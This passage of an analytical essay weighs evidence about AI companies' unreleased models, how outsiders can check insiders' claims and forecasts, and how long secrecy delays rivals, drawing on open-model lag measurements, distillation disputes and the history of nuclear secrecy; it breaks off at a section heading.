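In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that AI companies' internal models were three to nine months ahead of their public ones. If time horizons (the length of tasks that models can manage) double every four months, a three-month lead multiplies the time horizon by about 1.7 (2^(3/4)) and a nine-month lead by about 4.8 (2^(9/4)). So if the best public model has a time horizon of 16 hours, its developer's staff may be using one with a horizon of 27 to 76 hours.

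Anyone who knows the trend can do this calculation without seeing the internal model. A well-informed outsider therefore already expects, roughly, to hear insiders say that their next model is much better. The outsider should change a forecast only if the hidden model's lead is larger or smaller than the trend implies.

Companies seldom say when their staff began using a model, so most dated cases give only a minimum for the gap. In July 2025 OpenAI and DeepMind announced that new systems had scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal, on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students. Marcus (2025), in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, compared them with five earlier models that another group had tested. The best of these averaged 13 points, too few for a bronze. OpenAI had not yet named its system.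 Anyone judging only by the models on sale that month would have badly underestimated what the two companies had.

In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. On 9 June Anthropic published the safety report for Claude Fable 5, a model of the same family built for the general public. The gap of about three months is at the lower end of Kokotajlo's range, though Anthropic's staff presumably had the early version before METR did.

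People outside an AI company sometimes know about its internal models. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, writes in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (2026) that a start-up called Physical Superintelligence used an internal Claude model to prove a conjecture about quantum computing that he and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. He learned of the proof several weeks before it was announced in November and had to keep it secret until then.

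### Mathematics from unreleased models

Mathematical proofs are unusually good evidence about a hidden model, because people can check a proof without knowing anything about the system that found it. A computer can do much of the checking. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a small, well-tested program verifies every step. If Lean accepts a proof, the stated theorem follows from the axioms. A person still has to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean matches the announced result.

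noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release by OpenAI on 1 August 2026, with results on ten problems that had been stuck for at least a decade. OpenAI put the computing cost at about $2,000 for all ten. A much larger release followed on 6 October. According to thezvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, an internal model attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single standard prompt, and OpenAI published 722 manuscripts. It later withdrew three, none of which had a Lean proof.

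The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, studied the proof with Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture, and other specialists, then explained it in public lectures. By mid-November experts were still writing fuller accounts because OpenAI's version was hard for people to read. The proof of Aaronson's conjecture already had a Lean certificate, and four researchers from MIT and Stanford had written their own exposition of it.

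Anthropic's Riemann hypothesis proof, announced on 20 November, shows how checking can make motives less important. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* initially questions whether the announcement had to do with Anthropic's share sale. But strangers on the internet soon confirmed that Lean, a proof checker Anthropic didn't control, accepted the proof. They then cut it to 300,000 lines of code and later to 76,000. Leading mathematicians were only beginning to understand it.

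Claims without such a test have fared worse. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to SoylentNews, Thomas Bloom, who keeps the list, explained that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed. OpenAI's researchers admitted the mistake. Bloom knew more about the problems than they did, even though they had better access to the model.

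*On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, by the physicist and computer scientist Henry Yuen, gives a rare direct comparison between OpenAI's results and those from a public model. Yuen had left a problem about quantum games open in 2016, and OpenAI later sent him a proof. He recalls trying GPT-5.5 on the problem about a month before that, without much progress. OpenAI may have had a stronger model, or its researchers may have used a similar one more skilfully and for longer. Either way, customers could not have learned from the public model what OpenAI could do.

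These results should make outsiders expect more from AI in mathematics and in other work that a computer can check. They are weaker evidence about AGI, because OpenAI described its successes in more detail than its thousands of failures, and because developers' training methods suit mathematics better than they suit most professional work.

### What the companies measure themselves

Outsiders checking the claim that AI is automating AI research mostly have to rely on figures that the companies produced about themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. If those models consistently overrated Claude's role, both figures would be too high, so that alone can't easily explain such a steep rise. But the 26% figure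 also depends on what counts as leading, and nobody outside Anthropic has applied the definition to the same work.

OpenAI said the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. OpenAI based this judgment, too, on its own measurements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that a person had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

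OpenAI also publishes a series of results on real research tasks from its own work, which Ramez Naam reads as flat. A system could still be good enough to count as an intern while improving only slowly. But if progress is flat, the series shows little sign of AI research speeding itself up. OpenAI rated its own work here too, but self-interest is a less likely explanation for the result because it was unflattering.

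In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers, so the models could not have seen the answers. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who wrote the papers then judged the agents' results and rejected both. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result.

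Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and the test didn't include either company's best internal model. The original authors may also have been hard to please because they had already answered the questions in their own way. Still, the test separates engineering from judgment about what makes a good result, and the agents failed only at the second. This fits OpenAI's description of an intern better than the idea of a model that leads research.

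In July 2026, 1,224 frontier lab employees signed a letter saying that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". They asked the American government to help develop ways to slow AI progress if that became necessary. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* relays a count made soon after publication, when 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

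So people outside publicity departments hold the belief too. The low percentages don't show that everyone else disagreed, because the employee counts came from LinkedIn and include people who do no research. But the 1,224 signatures aren't independent of one another, since colleagues see the same internal charts and talk to each other. If the charts are misleading, the colleagues who rely on them will all be wrong.

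### How insiders' predictions turned out

In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. By Anthropic's own count, Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026. Fourteen months after the prediction, the share was still below 90% at a company that makes coding models, and it was presumably lower at most others. But Anthropic's share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, so anyone who expected little change there would have been further off than Amodei was.

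Other insiders have underestimated AI progress. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no model trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Chatbots could answer questions about such situations by 2023.

OpenAI did better with the research intern. In October 2025 Sam Altman set a target date of September 2026, and the company announced success on schedule. But this is weaker evidence of foresight than a correct forecast judged by somebody else, because a company can work towards its own target and decide what counts as reaching it.

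Having access to a model does not seem to let people predict what the next one will do. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an OpenAI essay from November 2026, Pachocki wrote that the company had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year, and that after one upgrade they began to produce groundbreaking answers. Pachocki and other former mathematicians found it "deeply surreal" to see questions they had long thought about resolved one after another in a chat channel. The results surprised them even though they had as much private evidence as anyone.

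A few cases cannot show whether insiders forecast better than outsiders overall, but they do suggest treating insiders' reports of what a model has already done differently from their forecasts. An employee who reports what a model has done has seen something that others have not. A forecast for three years away depends mostly on how long the trend will last, and insiders have far less of an advantage there. Outsiders will soon be able to check some of the companies' dates. Anthropic's official forecast of AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses" in a data centre is for early 2027, and OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

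### What Scott Aaronson knew

In November 2026 Aaronson set off a public alarm about AI companies' undisclosed results. According to Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026), he commented on his blog on 24 November that he had heard many rumours that OpenAI, Anthropic or both had a fast way to factor large numbers. RSA, an encryption method used across the internet, is secure only if nobody can do that. He later added that these were only rumours, and that what he considered almost certain fell far short of fast factoring.

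On 25 November he wrote that, based on several reliable sources, he was virtually certain the laboratories were withholding one or more startling developments in cryptography. He was much less confident about what these were, and warned that the story might have changed as people passed it on.

He was more precise on 27 November. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes him as saying he had "specific information" that the laboratories would soon publish a "major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis", the study of how to break codes. He said it would not endanger any system in use. He had also heard rumours of other discoveries that would be immediately dangerous. He had no specific information about those, but felt obliged to take them seriously.

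Three days later Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which hides information in many-dimensional grids of points. The American government has based two new encryption standards on lattice cryptography because cryptographers expect it to withstand quantum computers. An unreleased Claude model had found a quantum attack on some versions of the mathematical problem underlying it. The attack improves on older methods only for systems far larger than any in use. According to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), the attack would need a quantum computer with at least 2^1000 quantum bits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

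Aaronson's specific claim was therefore right. Anthropic had shown the results to several outside cryptographers on 16 November, eight days before his first comment, so his sources could have known about them. His broader expectation, that some of the new mathematics would break encryption now in use, has not come true so far.

The papers also can't show whether the rumours about factoring are true. A harmless result from Anthropic doesn't show what else it or OpenAI has found, so NPR went too far in writing that fears of a finding that would make modern cryptography useless had "proved unfounded". Nobody has publicly demonstrated a practical attack on RSA, and until somebody does, the rumours are only weak evidence that one exists. Aaronson's remarks weren't about AGI. At most, they confirmed that unreleased models were very good at mathematics, which the published proofs had already shown.

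Some commentators inferred much more. The Algorithmic Bridge took Aaronson's uncertainty as a sign that the laboratories were concentrating on preventing leaks. The Israeli news site ynet reported on a BBC interview in which the mathematician Marcus du Sautoy said that nobody was talking about the problem that electronic secrets depend on, and suggested that somebody might have solved it and everyone was keeping quiet. But a laboratory that had tried and failed to break RSA would probably keep quiet too.

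Coin Insider's *CIRG Launch Sparks AI Cryptography Speculation* reports that a few days earlier Chris Peikert, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, had asked the laboratories to remedy this by publishing their failed attacks as well and letting academic cryptographers use their strongest models. He thought the uncertainty itself did damage because it could lead people to abandon sound encryption. If a laboratory regularly reported its failed attacks on RSA and then stopped, outsiders would also have a reason to ask why.

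### Evaluators, investigators and employees

Outsiders can check some private claims without revealing to the public how a model works. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to *embedded evaluators*, people from an independent organisation who work inside an AI company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could test a model before its release, talk to the staff who trained it and compare the company's announcements with its records. They could then tell the public whether a claim is true.

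The value of outside evaluation depends on what evaluators may publish. Readers learned more from METR's study of Anthropic than they would have from Anthropic alone, but Anthropic's cuts limited what they could learn. Evaluators who need a company's permission to return also have a reason to soften their criticism. It would help if evaluators were guaranteed the right to publish their conclusions and to say whether the omitted evidence supports those conclusions.

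The lattice papers were checked differently, with the results going to specialists before the public. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) appeared on the day Anthropic published, so the public could read an independent opinion alongside the company's. The group's 21 members agreed that the attack was no practical threat, but thought it reasonable to expect improvements in the near future. They also advised combining encryption schemes based on different mathematics.

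The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that some experts blamed a lack of information for needless panic online and in boardrooms. Checking a result can take much longer than finding it. In an earlier project, Claude needed about a week to improve an attack on a weakened encryption method, and two researchers then spent almost a month making sure that it worked.

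Governments can ask companies for information that the public can't see. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that, hours before the papers appeared, two members of Congress requested a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and federal officials. In such a meeting, a company could describe a real danger to the people who must prepare for it. Voters would then have to trust the officials' account instead of the company's.

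Employees who report a danger are most useful when the company doesn't want outsiders to inspect it. The anonymous sources in the November Axios report could warn the public, but readers had no way to examine their evidence. A confidential channel to a regulator makes such claims easier to check, because an employee can identify the supporting documents and the regulator can demand them. California's law protects employees who report serious danger, but it may not cover one who reports only a belief that AGI is closer than the company admits.

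### Sealed predictions and proofs without details

A researcher who can't publish a forecast yet can still prove later that he or she made it. The method uses a *hash function*, a public procedure that turns any text into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the text changes the string completely, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find a second text that gives the same string. It takes three steps:

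1. The researcher writes down the prediction, adds a long random number, runs both through the hash function and publishes the resulting string with the date.
2. Until an agreed day, the researcher keeps the text and the random number secret.
3. On that day the researcher publishes both. Anyone can run them through the same function and see whether the string matches.

The random number prevents guessing. Without it, a competitor who suspected that the text was something like "AGI by June 2028" could hash that sentence with every plausible month and look for a match.

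Sealing a prediction shows that the researcher hasn't changed it since, but not that it was the only one. A researcher could seal 36 predictions, one for each month of the next three years, and open only the correct one. To rule this out, the researcher has to number the predictions in a public register and promise to open all of them. A sealed prediction doesn't help anyone who must decide today whether to believe it, but a record of such predictions would let outsiders see in a few years how often a company's private forecasts had been right.

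Some secrets can be checked at once. Scientific American reports that Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI start-up Cognition, posted a number of 130 digits followed by the words "divides RSA-260". RSA-260 is a famous challenge number, 260 digits long, that is the product of two secret primes. A computer can confirm the division immediately, even though Lu's post didn't say how he had found the factor. (The RSA keys that protect most websites are more than twice as long.)

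Google used a more general technique in spring 2026, after it designed a more efficient way for a quantum computer to break a common type of encryption. Aaronson's *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* describes how Google avoided giving attackers the design by publishing a *zero-knowledge proof*, which proves mathematically that the design exists but reveals nothing else about it.

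Two weeks later the security company Trail of Bits published a proof that it had an even better design, although it had no such design. It forged the proof by exploiting bugs in Google's proof software, as it explained in *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026). Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims still stood. Outsiders could find the bugs because Google had published the software, even though it kept the design secret.

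An AI company could use such techniques to show that it has a certain proof or has factored a certain number. They are much less suited to showing that AGI is two years away, because no short calculation would confirm it.

### OpenAI's perplexity figures

Pachocki tried something simpler in November 2026, when he published one measurement and kept the methods behind it private. His essay gives the *perplexity* of OpenAI's models, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its log-perplexity is

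−(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

where N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began solving open mathematical problems about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, which are usual in the field, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

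Pachocki argued that new abilities tend to appear as the number falls, even though these gains look small. He expected more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.7 but didn't know what they would be. He acknowledged that the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but a rival learns from them only how well OpenAI's training works, not how to copy it.

The figures also let outsiders see part of the gap between OpenAI's internal and released models. thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the chart shows a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and a further one to OpenAI's next internal model. Outsiders can rarely compare an unreleased model with its predecessors on the same scale.

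But perplexity can be badly misleading on its own. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar scores because most of OpenAI's progress in between came from teaching models to reason after the first stage of training. Someone who had seen only this chart in late 2025 would have thought the company was stuck. Pachocki listed this weakness himself, and also noted that nobody knows the lowest possible score and that companies use different test texts. In PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers add that a model with a low score isn't necessarily accurate.

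OpenAI calculated the scores on its own private code, so most outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. Microsoft could, because it had access to the same test set and divides text into tokens in the same way. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, close to the score of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. This gives some reassurance that the scale works outside OpenAI, though it doesn't confirm OpenAI's own scores. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubted this but could not rule it out.

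Anthropic had not published equivalent figures. Nathan Calvin, who had no inside information, suspected that the figures were in the parts of METR's study that Anthropic had removed. thezvi thought Anthropic should release them but noted that the law might prevent it, because companies that have just sold shares to the public face restrictions on what they can say, in Anthropic's case until 14 December. A company may therefore withhold evidence about the pace of AI for reasons unrelated to rivals or safety.

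OpenAI's curve falls steeply in 2026. Pachocki attributed this mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power, and in smaller part to automation, although AI had made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models. His explanation is the most important claim for judging whether AI research has begun to speed itself up, but the curve can't confirm it because it would look the same whatever the cause. An embedded evaluator could check by examining which ideas improved the models and whether people or AI came up with them.

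## Whether secrecy slows rivals

Premise 3 of the argument for secrecy is that withholding information delays others. Few defenders of secrecy expect a method to stay secret permanently, so the argument depends on how long the delay lasts. Bostrom and Aschenbrenner both imagined a leading developer spending six extra months on safety, so six months is a rough standard for a useful delay.

### GPT-2

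In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue text so fluently that the company worried that people might use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI published the method and a much smaller version, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the data. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, report that OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The term "responsible disclosure" comes from computer security, where researchers often tell a software maker about a flaw before telling the public.

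Other people soon built similar models. A team at the University of Washington made Grover, designed to write fake news so that researchers could learn to detect it. In June, Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich and later the head of Conjecture, announced that he had reproduced GPT-2 and would release his copy, but he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a copy in August to show that withholding the model was futile. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000. OpenAI said that month that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It released the full model on 5 November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

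OpenAI had gained about six months before anyone published a full-sized copy. This is weak evidence about the effect of keeping methods secret, because OpenAI had published the method and the students needed only data and computing power. It does show that withholding weights achieves little when the method is public and training is cheap. Training a leading model now costs far more than two students could raise, so the same policy would exclude more people today, though not a large company or a state. The delay also depended partly on people like Leahy, who could have ended it sooner and chose not to.

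### From o1 to R1

OpenAI hid much more about o1, its first *reasoning model*, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released a preview on 12 September 2024 but did not publish the training method, and it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model on 20 November. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which roughly matched o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek also published R1's weights and a paper explaining how it trained the model.

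DeepSeek's R1 came out 130 days after the o1 preview. The Brown students' copy of GPT-2 took about 190 days, even though OpenAI had published GPT-2's method. DeepSeek also caught up with less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the amount used to train R1 at about a tenth of a speculative estimate for o1.

The 130-day gap understates OpenAI's lead, because its staff had a working version before September. The gap also doesn't show how DeepSeek caught up. DeepSeek was already working in the same direction, and in February 2024 it had published the learning algorithm it later used for R1. OpenAI's announcement then showed every competitor that the approach worked, and the company could hardly have sold the model without revealing this. Epoch AI compares the effect to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed once one had shown it was possible.

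Another possible explanation is that DeepSeek trained on hidden reasoning it had obtained from OpenAI's models. OpenAI accused it of this, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. If the accusation is true, OpenAI might have lengthened the interval by guarding its product better, but otherwise this would have made little difference.

### How far behind the open models are

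Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight* model and test it freely, so these models provide the best measure of how long an ability stays with the companies that developed it first. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

In May 2026 Epoch AI used its capabilities index to estimate how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. This test was generous, because Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in just 5% of the simulations used to allow for uncertainty. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score, the lag was six months.

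In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared AI models' hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using 70 short tasks and simulated attacks on whole networks. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, gives later figures.

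| Measurement | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to October 2025 | Open and closed models, many benchmarks | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | The same | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Open and closed models, hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | The same | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | The same, with Epoch's own index | 6 to 7 months |
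| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models, many benchmarks | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

The true lag is probably longer than most of these figures. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at the public ones, and that the leading companies don't always release their best models. If Kokotajlo was right that internal models are 3 to 9 months ahead of public ones, a 4-month lag becomes 7 to 13 months, minus the lead of any models the open developers are holding back. AISI cautioned that its result did not predict how soon open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The Decoder reported that when the British and American institutes later tested the open model Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models.

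A lag of this size is close to the six months that Bostrom and Aschenbrenner had in mind, but well short of the one or two years Aschenbrenner wanted. It leaves time for some safety work, but only if a company uses nearly all of the lag for it.

The leading American companies are much closer to one another. In Epoch AI's data from May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155. These differences are smaller than the margins of error. None of the four publishes its full training methods, so secrecy has not given any of them a long lead over the others, at least in released models.

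### How a company loses its lead

A rival can discover a secret method independently. Researchers who have read the same papers and face the same problems often try the same things, and knowing that a competitor has succeeded helps them choose where to look. Epoch AI gives the example of DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold 2, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Secrecy can't prevent independent discovery, although hiding the success as well as the method may delay it.

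Employees also take what they know to their next employer. For example, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it now competes with OpenAI for the lead. Even if a company forbids departing employees to take documents, they still remember which experiments failed. Epoch points out that researchers move in both directions, so the leading companies learn from the others too. The leading companies can also pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

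A laboratory can train its model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, without making a discovery of its own or having an informant. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By autumn Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese laboratories. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone.

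These counts don't show how much the accused companies gained. Nathan Lambert, who helps build open models, estimated in Interconnects that the February total was between 150 and 400 billion tokens, nearly all of it from MiniMax and Moonshot. That is enough to improve a model noticeably in the later stages of training. DeepSeek's share, about 150,000 exchanges, was too small to matter. He doubted that distillation was crucial to the Chinese laboratories' progress, because large-scale reinforcement learning requires a model to learn from its own attempts, which another model's answers can't replace. Epoch AI guessed that distillation might reduce the computing power a company needs by a factor of several, but probably not by a factor of ten.

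Both sides have a stake in this dispute. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and counted the exchanges itself. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and noted that the whole industry uses distillation. But Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later added to its list.

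A company can keep its training methods secret and still lose ground through distillation, because a rival needs only the model's answers. To prevent this, the company has to restrict who can use the model or detect the copying. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new safeguards had cut the amount of data harvested by 90 to 99%. Soon afterwards, anonymous sources claimed that DeepSeek and Moonshot had turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra instead. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* stresses that nobody has published technical evidence for this. If the claim is true, one company's defences are of limited use when rivals can copy a similar model from another company.

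Aschenbrenner worried most about theft. In early 2023 a hacker got into a forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their technology, though not into the systems where the company builds its models. OpenAI told its staff but not the public, who learned of it from the New York Times more than a year later. That spring, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. Companies may not notice a theft, or may not announce it, so the known cases don't show how often it happens.

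### Methods and computing power

Guarding methods is only worthwhile if methods explain much of a company's lead. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure this with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and fitted the equation

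ln(y/(1 − y)) = b₀ + b₁ log(c) + period + company + remainder

Here y is the share of questions the model gets right and c is the computing power used to train it. The period term captures progress that reached the whole field by a given date. The company term captures whatever lets one developer consistently get more from the same computing power, which the paper calls its "secret sauce". The remainder covers everything particular to one model.

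Using ten times the computing power raised the log-odds of a right answer by 0.79. That multiplies the odds by about 2.2, enough to take a model from 50% of questions correct to about 69%. Between early 2023 and late 2024, progress shared across the field improved results as much as using 7.5 times the computing power would have. Efficiency also varied between companies. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its computing power as small developers did, and Microsoft got about 60 times as much.

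For the best models, though, computing power mattered far more than anything else. It accounted for 77% of the top model's performance in the first period and 88% in the last, when the top model was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues concluded that no company or country is likely to keep a lead without better access to computing power. Methods mattered much more for small, cheap models. The computing power major developers needed to reach a fixed, low score fell fiftyfold.

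These results support only part of Aschenbrenner's argument. A 7.5-fold gain in under two years is roughly threefold a year, which matches his estimate for algorithms. But he assumed that the gains would stay with American laboratories if they kept their secrets, and this gain spread through the field while the leading companies had largely stopped publishing. The leaders may also have had improvements that did not spread, and these would appear partly in the company term.

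However, the equation probably understates the value of secrets. It counts only the computing power used in the final training run, and AI companies use most of theirs for experiments. A rival who learns which method works can skip many of those experiments, and the figures don't include that saving. A method that works only in very large models would also look like an effect of scale. On the other hand, "secret sauce" here includes learning from another company's model, which is not a secret method. Microsoft's models in this period were mostly small and trained partly on text that larger models had written.

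The data also end soon after R1 appeared, so they provide little evidence about the reinforcement learning that has driven much of the progress since. And OpenAI never disclosed how much computing power GPT-4.5 used, so the 88% depends on an estimate.

Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion by comparing budgets. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu (the maker of GLM) combined. Epoch doubted that imitation, new staff and clever engineering could make up for a tenfold difference. If Epoch is right, restrictions on chip exports may explain more of the Chinese companies' lag than secrecy does.

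### The missing comparison

The lag of four to seven months arose while the leading companies withheld most of their methods but also sold access to their models, announced their successes and hired one another's staff. Nobody knows how long the lag would have been if the companies had published everything, so nobody knows how much time their secrecy gained. Estimating what Aschenbrenner's lockdown would add would also require knowing what happens when companies publish nothing and let hardly anyone use their models.

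The observed lag alone does not show how much time secrecy gained the leader. Epoch supposes that even a rival who learned a new model's methods on the day of its release would need about three months to train its own. If that is right, secrecy gained one month of a four-month lag, or four months of a seven-month lag. But if the leader would otherwise have published each method as soon as it worked, several months before releasing the model, the rival could have trained its model at the same time as the leader. In that case, secrecy gained the whole lag.

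In a rough comparison, Meta took less time to catch up with GPT-4 than with GPT-3, although OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4. OpenAI described GPT-3 in detail in May 2020, including its size and how much data it used, and Meta took almost two years to share a model of the same size and similar ability with researchers. OpenAI withheld all such details about GPT-4 in March 2023, and Meta released a comparable open-weight model 16 months later. ChatGPT had appeared in between and companies were spending far more on catching up, so the shorter lag doesn't mean that secrecy backfired. But it does suggest that money and motivation can outweigh a policy on publishing.

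### What the nuclear cases show

Both sides of the debate cite the early history of nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner cites the graphite measurement and Kokotajlo cites the Manhattan Project, but historians' accounts complicate both examples.

Leo Szilard began campaigning for secrecy in February 1939, weeks after physicists learned that uranium atoms could split. If each split released spare neutrons, a chain reaction might be possible. Szilard asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris to keep any such result private, and persuaded Fermi and other physicists in America to withhold theirs. Joliot-Curie refused, partly because related American work had already reached the press, and his team published in April. The agreement then collapsed, as the historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a Secret* (1976). Within days of the French paper, two German physicists wrote to the military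 about a possible nuclear explosive.

Szilard was right that publication would alert Germany, but one group was enough to defeat his plan for secrecy. He had more success in 1940, when American journals began holding back papers on fission. Louis Turner of Princeton agreed not to publish his idea that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new material for bombs. That July Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who had not seen Turner's paper, proposed much the same idea in Germany.

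The graphite measurement also mattered less than Aschenbrenner believed. Mark Walker reports in *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989) that another physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, traced the trouble with German graphite to impurities. The army knew this but thought making graphite pure enough would cost too much when it could get heavy water from Norway. By early 1942 it had also decided that nuclear weapons would come too late to affect the war, and it never paid for the enormous factories they required. Fermi's silence may have helped keep Germany on a slower path, but the lack of investment mattered more.

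Secrecy can alert rivals to the work it is meant to hide. Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov searched recent journals for responses to a discovery he had made about uranium. He found none, and noticed that America's leading nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded, correctly, that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin that April to urge him to start a Soviet project. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), gives more weight to spies than to the letter, since they had sent Moscow a British report on the subject the previous autumn. An AI company that suddenly stops publishing on one subject could give a competitor the same kind of clue, though a company that publishes little on any subject gives away less.

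Soviet spies later obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, copied it. Meanwhile, nearly all of Congress knew nothing about the project. Officials briefed a handful of its leaders in 1944 to get money for it. Harry Truman, who had led a Senate inquiry into war spending, learned the main facts only after he became president. Kokotajlo was therefore right about who knew and who didn't. But the Soviet Union still needed four years to build a bomb after it had the design, largely because it lacked uranium and the plants to process it. Holloway thought it could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without any spying.

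Computing power now limits AI development much as uranium limited bomb-making, which is a reason to think that a rival with the methods but few chips would still be slow. The comparison fails for model weights, because a stolen bomb design still required uranium to build, while a stolen model needs only enough chips to run it, far fewer than training takes. The Manhattan Project also had no customers who could learn from its product by using it. Its scientists worked for one government in guarded towns, while AI researchers can resign and join a competitor.

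### When publication helps defenders more

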